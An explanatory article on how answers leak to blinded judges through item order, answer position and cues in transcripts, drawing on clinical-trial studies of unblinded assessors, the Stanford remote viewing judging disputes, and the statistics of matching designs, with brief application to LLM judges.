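# Information leakage in blinded judging: test order, answer position and cues in transcripts

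## What blinded judging is and how an answer can leak to the judge

In blinded judging, the judge does not know the correct answer, or does not know who or what produced the thing being judged. A wine taster who scores from numbered glasses judges blind, and so does a surgeon who rates how well a fracture has healed without knowing which treatment the patient had. The practice is most formal in medicine, where *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* describes blinding as hiding from participants, clinicians and researchers which treatment each patient receives. Researchers in parapsychology, educational testing and the evaluation of AI models use blinding for much the same reason as in medicine. A judge who knows what the answer ought to be may score towards it without meaning to. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that researchers should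 take care early because no analysis can reliably remove this kind of bias once it has entered the data.

Blinding can fail even when nobody tells the judge what the researchers meant to hide. The judge may be able to infer it from the order of the items, the position of an answer on the page or a stray phrase in a transcript.

### The parts of a blinded study

Suppose a study compares two chatbots on 100 questions, called items. Each chatbot answers every question, and a researcher keeps a list, called the key, of which chatbot wrote which answer. The key stays hidden until the judging ends. The judging package is everything the judge receives: the texts, labels, file names and instructions, and the order in which they arrive. The judge returns a verdict on each item. The researcher then opens the key and turns the verdicts into a score, such as 58 wins for one chatbot and 42 for the other.

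Most blinded judging involves one of four tasks, two of which use transcripts (written records of what a person or a model said).

| Task | What the judge does | What the key records |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Pairs each transcript with one entry on a list of places, pictures or objects | The target, that is, the entry that belongs to each transcript |
| Comparing | Picks the better of two answers | Which system or person wrote which answer |
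| Grading | Gives one answer a mark | The system, person or treatment behind the answer |
| Labelling | Decides whether a transcript has some property, such as containing a lie | The condition behind the transcript, such as an instruction to lie |

In matching and labelling, the verdict is a guess at the key, so a hint about the key can lead directly to correct verdicts. A judge who compares or grades gives an opinion about quality and doesn't need to think about the key, so a hint does harm only if it biases that opinion.

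The judge may be a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot. An LLM judge takes in the question, the answers and a set of scoring instructions as text and returns a verdict. Model developers rely on such judges because much of what they want to test, such as summaries, medical advice and long conversations, has no single correct wording that a simple program could check. People can grade these answers, but an evaluation may produce many thousands of them, and the developer will want to run it again on the next version of the model. An LLM judge makes that affordable. It also makes the judging package unusually easy to inspect, since the package is just the text (and any files) that the model receives. The chatbots' names are easy to leave out of that text, but it still contains the order and style of the answers.

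### What counts as a leak

A leak is any way the judging package lets the verdict follow the key without an assessment of the quality under test. The last condition matters because verdicts should follow the key when one chatbot writes better answers. That chatbot should win more often, and the study is meant to detect this.

Some notation makes the difference exact. Let *Q* be the quality under test, *K* the key and *V* the verdict. A study has no leak when

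P(*V* | *Q*, *K*) = P(*V* | *Q*).

The equation means that, among answers of equal quality, a given verdict is equally likely whichever system produced the answer. If the two sides differ, something other than quality connects the verdict to the key. For a matching task, *Q* is how well the transcript actually describes the target. Researchers need a judge because they cannot observe *Q* directly, and for the same reason they cannot directly check the equation against their data. They have to design the study so that the equation holds, and then look for signs that it does not.

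Under this definition, a leak can happen without the judge cheating or even noticing. For example, a judge who prefers long answers will favour a wordy chatbot over a terse one without suspecting which is which, and this is a leak if length isn't part of the quality being tested.

Order is the simplest route. If a teacher covers the names on a pile of exam papers but leaves the pile in alphabetical order, anyone with the class register can work out whose paper is whose. A leak by position can affect the judgment even if the judge never works out which answer is which. If the host of a tasting always pours the house wine into the left-hand glass, guests who start with that glass and favour whatever they taste first will tend to favour the house wine. The remaining route is a cue in the text. An employer may remove names from job applications to hide the applicants' sex, but a letter that mentions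 captaining the women's rugby team can still reveal it.

In each of these cases, withholding the key was not enough, and the same thing happens in research. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), excluded trials whose blinded assessors had plainly found out the treatment, for instance because an X-ray showed ceramic material that revealed the experimental treatment. The assessors had to judge the X-ray itself, so nobody could leave it out. In another study of hip fractures, researchers digitally altered the X-rays to disguise the type of implant. Patients can also reveal the treatment. In *Study Protocol*, the plan for a trial of Jintiange capsules in people with a herniated disc in the lower back, patients know their own treatment, so staff must remind them before every assessment not to tell the assessor. In the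 Stanford remote viewing experiments of the 1970s, where people tried to describe distant places they could not see, the transcripts that judges had to match to the places contained remarks about earlier sessions.

Blinding a judge usually requires someone to edit the material the judge sees, as Hróbjartsson and colleagues did in their own work. Team members had to rate each trial for weaknesses that might distort its comparison, and knowing the result might have influenced their ratings. For 16 of the trials, two raters therefore worked at a different location from the rest of the team, using PDFs in which their colleagues had blanked out every table, graph and passage that gave the results.

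### A biased judge and a leaking study

Bias and leakage are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Suppose a judge compares answers from systems A and B on 100 questions. In 20 of the pairs, spread at random, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. In the other 80, the judge weighs the answers properly. Favoring an answer because of where it appears is called position bias, and researchers have measured it in LLM judges. Its effect on the score depends on where the researcher puts A's answers. The table gives A's expected wins out of 100.

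| Place of A's answers | A and B equally good | A better in 70% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First in a random half of the pairs | 50 | 66 |
| Always first | 60 | 76 |
| Always second | 40 | 56 |

If A comes first in half the pairs, the habit makes the result less accurate. A should win 70 pairs but wins 66, because the 20 careless verdicts split evenly and move the result towards a tie. Neither system gains an advantage from its position, though, so two equal systems still come out equal. If A always comes first, the same habit gives A ten extra wins, and two equal systems score 60 to 40.

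The general formula is short. If the judge decides a share *h* of the pairs by position alone, A wins a share *q* of the pairs that the judge assesses properly, and A comes first in a share *p* of all pairs, then A's expected win rate is

(1 − *h*)*q* + *hp*.

The part that favours one side is *h*(*p* − ½). It is zero if the judge has no habit (*h* = 0) or if position has no link to the key (*p* = ½). Setting *p* to ½ is much easier than ridding a judge of a habit, because it only requires randomising positions with a coin or a line of code.

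The same applies to other habits. A lenient grader who adds a mark to every essay barely affects a comparison between two schools. But if the grader is lenient only with neat handwriting, and one school teaches handwriting, that school gets more of the extra marks and the comparison is biased. A leak can also affect a judge with no bad habits. In a matching task, if the transcript and the list of targets both carry dates, even a perfectly careful judge can pair them by date.

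### What happens when assessors know the treatment

The best measurement of how much blinding matters comes from clinical trials in which a blinded and a non-blinded assessor scored the same outcome in the same patients. The non-blinded assessor knew which patients had received the new treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues searched for such trials and obtained usable results for 21 of them, with 4,391 patients. Every outcome was yes-or-no, such as whether a wound had healed, and most required considerable judgement.

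For each trial they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and one from the non-blinded assessments. The odds of failure in a group are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided the non-blinded odds ratio by the blinded one. If knowing the treatment made no difference, the result would be near 1. The pooled figure was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96, which means that the non-blinded odds ratios were on average 36% lower and exaggerated the treatment's benefit. The non-blinded estimate was more favourable to the treatment in 15 of the 21 trials.

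Because this design pairs two assessments of the same patients, differences between patients cannot explain a gap between the assessments, but other differences in how they were assessed might. In one trial of treatments for facial folds, for example, the blinded evaluators worked from photographs while the non-blinded clinician looked at the patient's face. Every trial had at least one such complication, though Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that these drove the result.

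The breakdown of the errors shows that non-blinded assessors were more optimistic than blinded assessors about both control and treated patients. In the control groups they recorded 563 failures where the blinded assessors recorded 686, which is 18% fewer. Among the treated patients they recorded 421 against 649, or 35% fewer. If they had been equally generous to both groups, the comparison between treatment and control would have been roughly unchanged. The optimism shared across both groups is a bias towards leniency, while the extra optimism about treated patients is the effect of leakage, because it required knowing who had been treated.

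In the median trial, changing the verdict on 3% of the patients would have removed the exaggeration. In an invented trial with 50 patients in each group, a blinded assessor finds 10 failures among the treated and 15 among the controls, so the odds ratio is (10/40) ÷ (15/35), or 0.58. A non-blinded assessor agrees except on three treated patients, whose wounds look healed enough to count as successes, which lowers the odds ratio to (7/43) ÷ (15/35), or 0.38. The two assessors agree on 97 patients out of 100, but the ratio of their odds ratios is 0.65, almost exactly the average that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found. High agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that no leak exists.

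*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of studies of this kind, reports the 0.64 along with two other estimates for subjective outcomes, which show the same tendency. Non-blinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 of a standard deviation on measurement scales, such as severity scores. When the outcome was the time until an event, the ratio of hazard ratios was 0.73.

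Later estimates of the effect on odds ratios are smaller. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three studies of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials, and estimated the effect at 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), an exaggeration of 14%. They rated the certainty of that evidence as moderate. A wider search, which ran to 2024 and included measurement scales as well as yes-or-no outcomes, produced an estimate of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) across 43 trials.

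*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), a large study, compared trials that had blinded assessors with other trials of similar treatments that had not. It found no clear difference in estimated treatment effects. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes the ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), and it showed no clear relation to how subjective the outcome was. Hróbjartsson is also an author of this study, so the result does not come from a rival research group.

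Misclassification seems a likelier explanation for the null result than confounding. Trials with blinded assessors did tend to be better run in other respects, but Moustgaard and colleagues point out that this should make the lack of blinding look worse than it is, which would not explain a null result. They often had to infer from a publication whether the assessors were blind, and they counted a placebo-controlled drug trial described as "double blind" as having blinded assessors unless the text indicated otherwise. A trial in which the treatment assignments had leaked to the assessors would therefore be counted as blinded, which would pull the ratio towards 1.

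The within-trial comparisons deserve more weight on the narrow question of how knowing the key affects a judge, because both sets of assessors judge the same patients. However, trials with two sets of assessors are unusual and may not resemble other trials. The direction of the average effect looks fairly secure for outcomes that call for judgement, but its size is uncertain, with pooled figures ranging from 14% to 36%.

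Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their pooled figure to correct the result of a single study, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on what the particular assessors hoped or expected to see. In one of the 21 trials, which compared oral and intravenous versions of a drug, the non-blinded assessors were strongly biased the other way, in favour of the control.

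## The Stanford remote viewing transcripts and the judges who matched them

The judges in the remote viewing experiments at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) were meant to be blinded, unlike the assessors in those clinical trials, who knew the treatment by design. Two SRI physicists, Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ, announced that they had measured remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe unseen places. A committee of the US National Research Council later called the case for remote viewing "virtually nonexistent" in the National Academies' *Paranormal Phenomena* (1988).

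The judging is worth auditing because many details of it later became public. A critic obtained many of the transcripts, the main judge described in a letter what he had received, and both critics and supporters repeated the matching with new judges.

### How a car journey became a score

Puthoff and Targ (1976) describe the procedure in *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances*. A division director at SRI, who had no other part in the research, chose more than 100 places within half an hour's drive and kept their names in a safe, on cards in sealed envelopes. For each session he drew one card by random number and gave it to the travellers, who drove to the place. The subject, who would try to describe the place, stayed in the laboratory with an experimenter who knew neither the destination nor the other places on the cards. After half an hour the subject began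 to talk into a tape recorder and make sketches, and the experimenter asked questions. When the travellers came back, they compared notes with the subject and took the subject to the site.

The blind looks sound up to this point, since nobody in the room knew the answer. After nine sessions with one subject, a judge received the nine typed transcripts with any drawings, visited the nine places in turn, and at each place ranked all nine transcripts from 1 (best match) to 9 (worst). The subject's score was the sum of the ranks that the judge gave to the correct transcripts. A perfect score is 9, and guessing gives 45 on average. As a check, five more judges visited the places and paired each transcript with one of them. Guessing gets one pair right on average.

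Two people completed nine sessions each. Pat Price was a former police commissioner and city councilman whom Puthoff and Targ classed as experienced. Hella Hammid, a professional photographer, was a beginner.

| | Price | Hammid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript ranked first | 7 sites | 5 sites |
| Correct transcript ranked second | none | 4 sites |
| Correct transcript ranked lower | 2 sites (third and sixth) | none |
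| Sum of ranks | 16 | 13 |
| Correct pairs, five further judges | 7, 6, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 3, 2, 2 |

Luck doesn't plausibly explain either sum, so something connected the judge's rankings to the key. Puthoff and Targ thought it was the accuracy of the descriptions.

### What the judge received

According to Puthoff and Targ, the Price transcripts reached the judge unedited, unlabelled and in random order. Leaving a transcript unedited prevents an experimenter from improving a description after seeing the site, but it also keeps everything else that people said while the tape was running, including remarks about the date and earlier trips. The random order applied only to the transcripts. The judge travelled from site to site with a list of places, and Puthoff and Targ did not explain how they had ordered it.

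In *Psychics and Scientists*, a review of a book by Puthoff and Targ, the University of Oregon psychologist Ray Hyman (1977) complained that they described the sessions much more fully than the judging. He wanted to know how they had randomised the judge's material and the order of the site visits. After every session, the subject and the investigators talked at the site about how well the description fitted, and Hyman was also concerned that he saw no account of what kept this talk from reaching a potential judge. The judge who ranked the transcripts was an SRI research analyst.

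The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann repeated the SRI experiments and could not confirm the results, as they reported in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments* (1978). They then tried to find out why SRI's judges had succeeded when their own had not. Marks gives the fullest account of what they found in *Remote Viewing Revisited* (1982).

Puthoff and Targ turned down repeated requests for the transcripts. In May 1979 Puthoff explained that blind analysis of the material was still going on and that early release would spoil it. That is a legitimate reason for a delay, but Marks was still waiting three years later. Arthur Hastings, SRI's main judge, lent Marks all nine Price transcripts and showed him six of the nine from Hammid, but soon asked for them back because they had become "confidential".

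Most of the text tried to describe a place, but the transcripts also contained dates, times, mentions of earlier targets and comments by the experimenters. In one session Targ encouraged Price by saying "Nothing like having 3 successes behind you," from which any reader could tell that the session was the fourth.

The list of places that SRI supplied to Hastings was in the order of use, so a judge who knew a session's number could find the right place by counting down the list. Hastings gave Marks a copy, and the fourth place on it was the marina in Redwood City, the correct answer for the fourth session. Randomizing the list would have prevented this, but shuffling the transcripts did not, because they still contained the cues to their session numbers.

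In a letter to Marks of 10 July 1978, Puthoff denied that Hastings or any of the five further judges had known the order of the visits. On 25 August 1980 he wrote again and withdrew the denial for the Price series. He agreed that the published list of places was in order of use and that the judge had "inadvertently (through an error)" received it in that order. His retraction mentions only "the judge", so it is still unclear what order the other five worked from. There is no reason to think either letter was dishonest, and Puthoff probably believed in 1978 that his procedure had worked. The episode is a good reason to keep a copy of the exact package sent to judges, because four or more years later the people who prepared it may remember the plan better than what they actually sent.

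The records were also unreliable. SRI sent John Wilhelm, a journalist writing a book about the research, a supposedly complete transcript of the marina session. It lacked two of the nine pages in Hastings's copy, including the page with the remark about three successes. Marks leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. A photocopying accident would explain the gap as well as deliberate removal would. In either case, a reader of Wilhelm's copy could not have found the leak.

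Marks then tested whether the leak was large enough to matter. In a procedure he called "remote judging", he gave judges in New Zealand, who could not visit the sites, the incidental remarks from each Price transcript and the list of places in Hastings's order. By Marks's account, they matched the transcripts exactly as accurately as Hastings had.

### Three lists for the Hammid series

Puthoff and Targ (1979), in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments*, replied that criticism of the Price series could not apply to the later series. They wrote that in the later series they had shuffled the transcripts and the target list separately, and had checked the transcripts beforehand for phrases that might serve as cues.

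A May 1977 letter from Hastings to Marks complicates this defence, because Hastings recalled receiving three lists of the Hammid targets. One was in random order and seems to be the list Puthoff and Targ had in mind. Another was a map of the area with the nine sites marked by codes, and Marks found that the codes corresponded to the pairs of places a traveller visited on the same outing. The third was a set of loose pages, one for each place, and Hastings wrote down the order in which he had them.

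| Place | Order of use | Order of Hastings's pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI courtyard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Auditorium | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Merry-go-round (playground) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Methodist church | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Pumpkin patch | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Railroad bridge | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Pedestrian overpass | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Parking garage | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Bicycle shed | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Marks gives the correlation between the two orders as 0.833, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The squared differences add up to 20, so the standard formula for a rank correlation with nine items gives the same figure, 1 − (6 × 20) ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.833. Unlike the correlation, the table also shows that places from the same outing are always next to each other in the pages, although two outings are swapped and some pairs are reversed.

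Hastings specified that this was the order of the pages "as I now have them". He was writing in 1977, and the Hammid sessions that can be dated took place in the autumn of 1974, so the pages may have changed order in between. Careless handling would usually weaken a match with the order of use, however, and seems unlikely to have produced one this close. Somebody might have sorted the pages after the judging, and nobody can rule that out without a copy made at the time.

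If Hastings did have all three lists when he judged, the randomly ordered one offered no protection, because he could have read the order off whichever list preserved it.

### Matching the transcripts without the descriptions

An informative list order could help judges match transcripts to targets only if the transcripts also contained cues. Marks counted 24 cues in the six Hammid transcripts he was able to examine, four of which carried a date. Hastings told him that another transcript had contained the name of its target, but Hastings had returned that one to SRI. The numbers in the table are random labels.

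| Transcript | Some of the cues | Correct target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 September, 11:07; Targ is the traveller; talk of what happened "yesterday" | Merry-go-round |
| 8 | 18 September; Targ again; Hammid mentions one earlier session that day | Methodist church |
| 6 | Morning of 11 October; Puthoff is the traveller | Pumpkin patch |
| 9 | Second experiment of the morning, 11:45; Puthoff again | Railroad bridge |
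| 2 | 11 October, 3:45; Puthoff is on his way to the first of three sites | Pedestrian overpass |
| 7 | 4:15 to 4:30; Hammid has already drawn Puthoff's "first location" | Parking garage |

For the Hammid version of remote judging, three people received these cues, the target lists and the map. They saw none of Hammid's descriptions and none of the sites. One of them, Judge B, wrote down how he had reached his answers:

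1. He sorted the transcripts into pairs. Targ had made both trips on 18 September, so 3 and 8 belonged together. Puthoff had made the other trips. He had visited two places in quick succession on the morning of 11 October, which accounted for 6 and 9 and left 2 with 7.
2. In transcript 3, Hammid complained that Targ had said "I'll see you in church" as he left and that she could not get it out of her mind. Judge B therefore gave transcript 3 to the church and transcript 8 to the merry-go-round.
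3. Two visits in quick succession suggested two places close together. On the map this could mean the pumpkin patch and the railroad bridge, which were near neighbours, or the overpass and the parking garage, which were further apart.
4. An afternoon transcript mentioned the pumpkin field as a place that Hammid had already seen. The patch therefore belonged to the morning, and the bridge with it. That left the overpass and the garage for transcripts 2 and 7.
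5. He was unsure of the order within these last two pairs and settled on the patch for 6, the bridge for 9, the overpass for 2 and the garage for 7.

Judge B's last four answers were correct. He swapped the first two because Targ had made his joke about church before driving to the merry-go-round. The most blatant cue in the set was false, but Judge B still did very well because it misled him only about the order of two places he had already paired correctly.

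The table gives the rank that each judge assigned to the correct transcript.

| Target | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | SRI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodist church | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Merry-go-round | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parking garage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Railroad bridge | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pumpkin patch | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pedestrian overpass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Guessing with six transcripts gives an average sum of ranks of 21, and the pairs explain nearly all of the improvement on that. A judge who knows which two transcripts go with which two places, but not which is which, will get both right half the time (ranks 1 and 1) and both wrong half the time (ranks 2 and 2). That averages 3 for each pair and 9 for all three, and the remote judges scored 10, 8 and 8. Judge A also reversed exactly the two pairs that are in the wrong order in Hastings's pages. This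 may be a coincidence, but it is what would happen if Judge A had put the transcripts in sequence and then followed the pages.

Marks slightly overstates the comparison when he writes that Judge B beat the SRI judge. The remote judges had an easier task, because they ranked only six transcripts at each site while the SRI judge ranked nine. Removing three wrong transcripts from the SRI judge's rankings would either leave his sum of ranks at 9 or lower it, to as little as 6. The fair conclusion is that people with the cues and no descriptions did about as well as a judge who had both and had also visited the sites.

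The test cannot settle whether Hastings used the cues. He had a great deal of other material to work from, and he may have ignored the dates or taken them in without noticing. Not everyone who read the transcripts could exploit the cues, since two of the five additional judges found only two correct Hammid pairs each. No Hammid transcript ranked lower than second at its own site, as one would expect if the judge knew which places went together but was less sure of their order, although good descriptions could produce the same pattern.

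The uncertainty about Hastings weakens the study more than the criticism. Puthoff and Targ's argument required correct matches to be evidence of accurate descriptions. Since people can produce the same matches without reading a description, a correct match could come from an accurate transcript or from an inaccurate one that contains a cue such as a date. Marks's stronger claim, that the cues were enough to explain the entire Hammid effect, goes slightly beyond his data, because he had no access to the transcripts for the courtyard, the auditorium and the bicycle shed.

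The same thing happened in an experiment by Brenda Dunne and John Bisaha, where there was far less text to search. Two people described each place independently, and some of the judges had to pair up descriptions of the same place. Marks found that one transcript was labeled "Barb 5/9" and another "Steve B 5/9", and the judges paired those two correctly.

### Tart's second judging of the Price transcripts

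Charles Tart, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, responded to the critics' objection by removing the cues from the Price series and repeating the judging. His account accompanies the 1979 reply by Puthoff and Targ, who described him as independent. But he was sympathetic to their research, and "Remote Viewing", an article in the Society for Psychical Research's *Psi Encyclopedia*, lists him among the people who collaborated with the SRI laboratory at various times.

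Tart deleted every phrase that Marks and Kammann had objected to, anything else that might reveal the order of the sessions, and every remark that referred even indirectly to another session. He put the nine transcripts and the nine sites in separate random orders. His judge visited all the sites before reading anything, then returned to each one and scored every transcript against it from 0 (no resemblance) to 100. One site, a drive-in cinema, no longer existed, so she relied on the remains of its driveways and her memories of going there.

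She gave her highest mark to the correct transcript at seven of the nine sites. Five of those seven transcripts received 80 or more out of 100, and most of the wrong combinations received 0. She failed on the toll plaza and the church, where the original SRI judge had also not ranked the correct transcript first. Puthoff and Targ wrote that two transcripts had seemed to her to match no site, but Tart's table shows that she gave the toll plaza transcript 80 at the church. The result is otherwise impressive, and Tart and his colleagues concluded that they had refuted the explanation by cues.

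They had refuted one version of the criticism. As they quote it, Marks and Kammann had argued that correct matching was "impossible" without the cues. That claim was too strong, because a judge could match some transcripts from the descriptions alone. Asked to describe Hoover Tower at Stanford, Price said that the place "seems like it would be Hoover Tower". In the marina session he spoke of a boat dock and little sailing ships. For a swimming pool complex he drew one rectangular and one round pool with roughly the right dimensions, although he thought the place was a water filtration plant and added some tanks that were not there. Whether Price reached such answers by luck, by local knowledge or by some stranger route is a question about the sessions, but the answers mean that the cues do not have to account for all seven matches. The score is still unusable if nobody can separate the effect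 of the descriptions from the effect of the cues.

Tart chose his judge by testing two candidates, because he believed that matching takes skill and that an incompetent judge could miss a real effect. He took five transcripts from another successful SRI series, edited them himself and asked each candidate to match them to five places. One candidate got one right, the number expected by chance. The other got all five right, and Tart chose her as the judge.

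Choosing a judge in this way is not cheating. If the edited Price transcripts had contained nothing to connect them to their targets, even the best judge would have done no better than chance. Selection becomes a problem if the editing was imperfect. Tart prepared both sets of transcripts, and both came from the same laboratory, so a type of cue that he overlooked in the first set could easily have survived in the second. The test would then have selected the candidate who was better at noticing such cues, and the Price transcripts would have contained more of them for her to notice.

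Tart could have tested the candidates more safely by sending ordinary visitors to five places and having the candidates match the visitors' descriptions to those places. This would have measured matching skill without using any SRI material. He could also have let both candidates judge the Price series and reported both results. Instead, the published success came from a single judge, and the only other person who tried the test material had failed.

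Tart's treatment of the opposing evidence has the same problem. Marks and Kammann had chosen five edited Price transcripts whose resemblance to their targets nobody had discussed in print, and asked two psychologists to match them. The psychologists scored at chance. Tart suggested that they lacked either the skill or the motivation, and pointed out that his own judge's marks for the same five transcripts were well above chance. He may have been right about the psychologists, but his only measure of their skill was their failure on this task. If failures are always blamed on the judge, no result can count against the transcripts.

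The result therefore depended on how well he had edited the transcripts, and at the time nobody outside the group could check. There was already some reason for doubt, because Puthoff and Targ had called the Price transcripts unedited in 1976 but mentioned "light editing of transcript preambles" in the same series in 1979. They also assured readers that the later transcripts contained no usable cues, but Marks counted 24 in the Hammid transcripts from that later work.

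### The reply of 1986 and what remained in dispute

Until July 1985, critics could not examine the transcripts Tart had used. Marks and Christopher Scott reported in *Nature* the following year that cues remained after Tart's editing. They concluded that the SRI experiments had demonstrated only a repeated failure to remove the cues.

If they were right, Tart's refutation is unsupported, because he had to assume that the edited text was free of cues. The surviving cues may still not have been enough to produce seven correct matches. A cue that gives away one pairing is a much smaller problem than a set of dates that gives away the whole sequence. To tell which a judge had, someone would have to hand over only the surviving cues, as Marks had done with the Hammid material.

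The National Academies committee knew of the 1986 reply but wrote in 1988 that the dispute "still has not been settled". According to the committee, Puthoff and Targ did not deny that the Price transcripts contained clues, only that the clues were enough to explain the result. The committee also thought the argument over obvious cues had distracted people from a worse problem. The subject visited each site before describing the next, and editing the transcripts could not fix that.

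In 1988, both sides accepted that the original Price package contained cues, and Puthoff had admitted in writing that the list was in order of use. They still disagreed about how much of the score would remain without the leaked information. This is very hard to determine afterwards, because each new attempt needs a judge who has never read about the case, an editor whom both sides trust, and the complete transcripts, which only one side had for years.

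Later defenders mostly relied on newer data. Jessica Utts, a statistician whose review of the SRI programme the Psi Encyclopedia quotes at length, accepts that some of the early work had methodological problems. She argues that these problems cannot explain the results, because subjects did equally well in later experiments without them. Her argument is reasonable if the later experiments were as sound as she believes. Even then, the scores of 16 and 13 would have to be left out of the evidence.

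## Ordering the items and pairing them with targets

The order of the SRI list could help Hastings because he had to match a fixed set of transcripts to a fixed set of places. If each transcript had come with its own short list of places, knowing the order of the sessions would have been of very little use to him. The design also affects how many correct matches a judge can expect from guessing, and a researcher needs that number before calling any score impressive.

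### Guessing in a closed set

In closed-set matching, several transcripts share one list of targets and each target belongs to exactly one transcript, so the pairings depend on each other. The National Academies committee explained this with an imaginary study of two sessions. A guessing judge who matches the first transcript to the first target will almost certainly match the second transcript to the second target. Both pairings are then right or both are wrong, so the chance of a perfect score is one in two. If the pairings were independent, like two coin tosses, it would be one in four.

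With nine transcripts there are 9! = 362,880 possible pairings. Seven or more correct matches can arise in very few ways:

- All nine are correct in one pairing.
- Exactly eight can never be correct, because the ninth transcript would have only its own target left.
- Exactly seven are correct when the judge swaps two transcripts and gets the rest right. There are 36 ways to choose the two.

The chance of seven or more is therefore 37/362,880, about 1 in 9,800. Someone who wrongly treated the nine pairings as independent, each with a one-in-nine chance, would calculate

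36(1/9)⁷(8/9)² + 9(1/9)⁸(8/9) + (1/9)⁹ ≈ 0.000006,

or 6 in a million. The average number of correct guesses is one under either calculation, but the mistaken one makes the result look about 17 times less likely than it is.

Puthoff and Targ avoided this mistake in 1979, when they reported that the seven matches by Tart's judge had a probability below 1 in 10,000. They seem to have counted only the 36 ways of getting exactly seven matches. Including the perfect score, as is usual, raises the probability to just above 1 in 10,000, which makes no practical difference.

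Their earlier calculations assumed independence. According to the committee, Puthoff and Targ had reported statistically significant results (those that chance would produce less than 5% of the time) in five of their first six remote viewing experiments. James Kennedy, a parapsychology researcher, recalculated the probabilities in 1979 and found that only two of the five remained significant, as did only one of two successful replications by Bisaha and Dunne. Puthoff, Targ and a colleague did their own reanalysis that year with a method that allows for dependence, and still found five of six series significant.

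The right correction is hard to determine because it depends on how the judge worked. SRI's main judge could have ranked the same transcript first at two sites, and doing so freely would have made the rankings more nearly independent than in a strict one-to-one match. Diaconis (1978) complained more generally that tractable statistical models became less applicable as ESP researchers of the period adopted richer targets, freer responses and feedback. Even so, about a third of the early experiments remained successful after the corrections that the committee accepted. Statistical errors cannot explain those results, so a critic has to look for an information leak.

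### Giving each transcript its own pool

The committee recommended a separate pool of possible targets for each session. A researcher might choose four places for the first session, draw one at random as the target and use the other three as decoys, then choose four new places for the second session. The judge sees one transcript with its four places and ranks them before moving on to the next set. A guess has a one-in-four chance of being right in each session, regardless of the judge's earlier decisions.

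| Design for nine sessions | Places needed | Average correct guesses | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of nine, each place used once | 9 | 1 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Nine separate pools of four | 36 | 2.25 | 1 in 745 |
| Nine separate pools of nine | 81 | 1 | 1 in 163,000 |

The figure of 6 in a million is correct for the last design, but that design needs 81 places. Pools of four need far fewer, but seven correct matches are then weaker evidence, so the researcher has to run more sessions to compensate.

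Separate pools also make cues about order nearly useless. A judge who works out that a transcript comes from the third session learns nothing about which of the four places in its pool is the target. Separate pools don't protect against every cue, however. For example, a transcript that mentions snow will still match the one photograph taken in winter.

Sessions can be dependent in other ways. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Dealing with the Stacking Effect* considers three people who all give the same response when the chance of a hit is one in two. All three will be right half the time if they share a target, but only one time in eight if they have separate targets. Asking an LLM judge for three verdicts on the same answer raises a similar problem, because the verdicts will tend to be right or wrong together.

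### What partial knowledge of the order is worth

In a closed set, a judge can gain a lot from cues that don't identify any individual target. Suppose nine sessions took place over three days, with three sessions a day, and the judge can use dates to sort both the transcripts and the targets by day. If the judge knows nothing else and guesses within each day, one guess per day is right on average, so the expected score rises from one to three.

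The effect on high scores is much larger. Within a day, the judge gets all three right with probability 1/6, exactly one right with probability 1/2 and none right with probability 1/3. Seven or more correct matches require two perfect days and at least one hit on the other, which has a probability of

3(1/6)²(1/2) + (1/6)³ = 10/216.

That is about 1 in 22, compared with 1 in 9,800 for a judge without the dates.

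The expected score equals the number of groups, whatever their sizes. A judge who can only tell the earlier sessions from the later ones doubles the expected score, from one to two. Researchers therefore can't dismiss a few vague references to time in the transcripts just because none of them reveals an answer.

### How feedback can produce correct matches

Hyman and Kennedy independently realised that taking the SRI subject and experimenter to each site after the session could help the judge even if nobody mentioned an earlier target.

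In Hyman's example, which the committee quotes, the first target is Hoover Tower. The subject has just seen it and is unlikely to describe it again in the second session, so almost anything the subject says will fit the second target better than the first. If the second target is the Palo Alto train station, the third description will probably avoid both towers and stations. The descriptions become easier to match as the series goes on, although the subject has no information about the place the travellers are visiting.

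An extreme case shows that this could in principle produce a perfect score. Suppose the transcripts and targets are each numbered from 1 to *n* in session order, and transcript *t* rules out targets 1 to *t* − 1 but contains no other information.

1. Transcript *n* rules out every target except *n*, so the judge must pair it with target *n*.
2. Transcript *n* − 1 rules out targets 1 to *n* − 2. Target *n* has gone, so only target *n* − 1 is left.
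3. The same reasoning applies to each earlier transcript in turn, until transcript 1 receives target 1.

Only the correct matching remains possible, although no transcript describes its own target. The first transcript could even be blank. The judge can infer the order of the sessions from the pattern of exclusions, so doesn't need to be told it.

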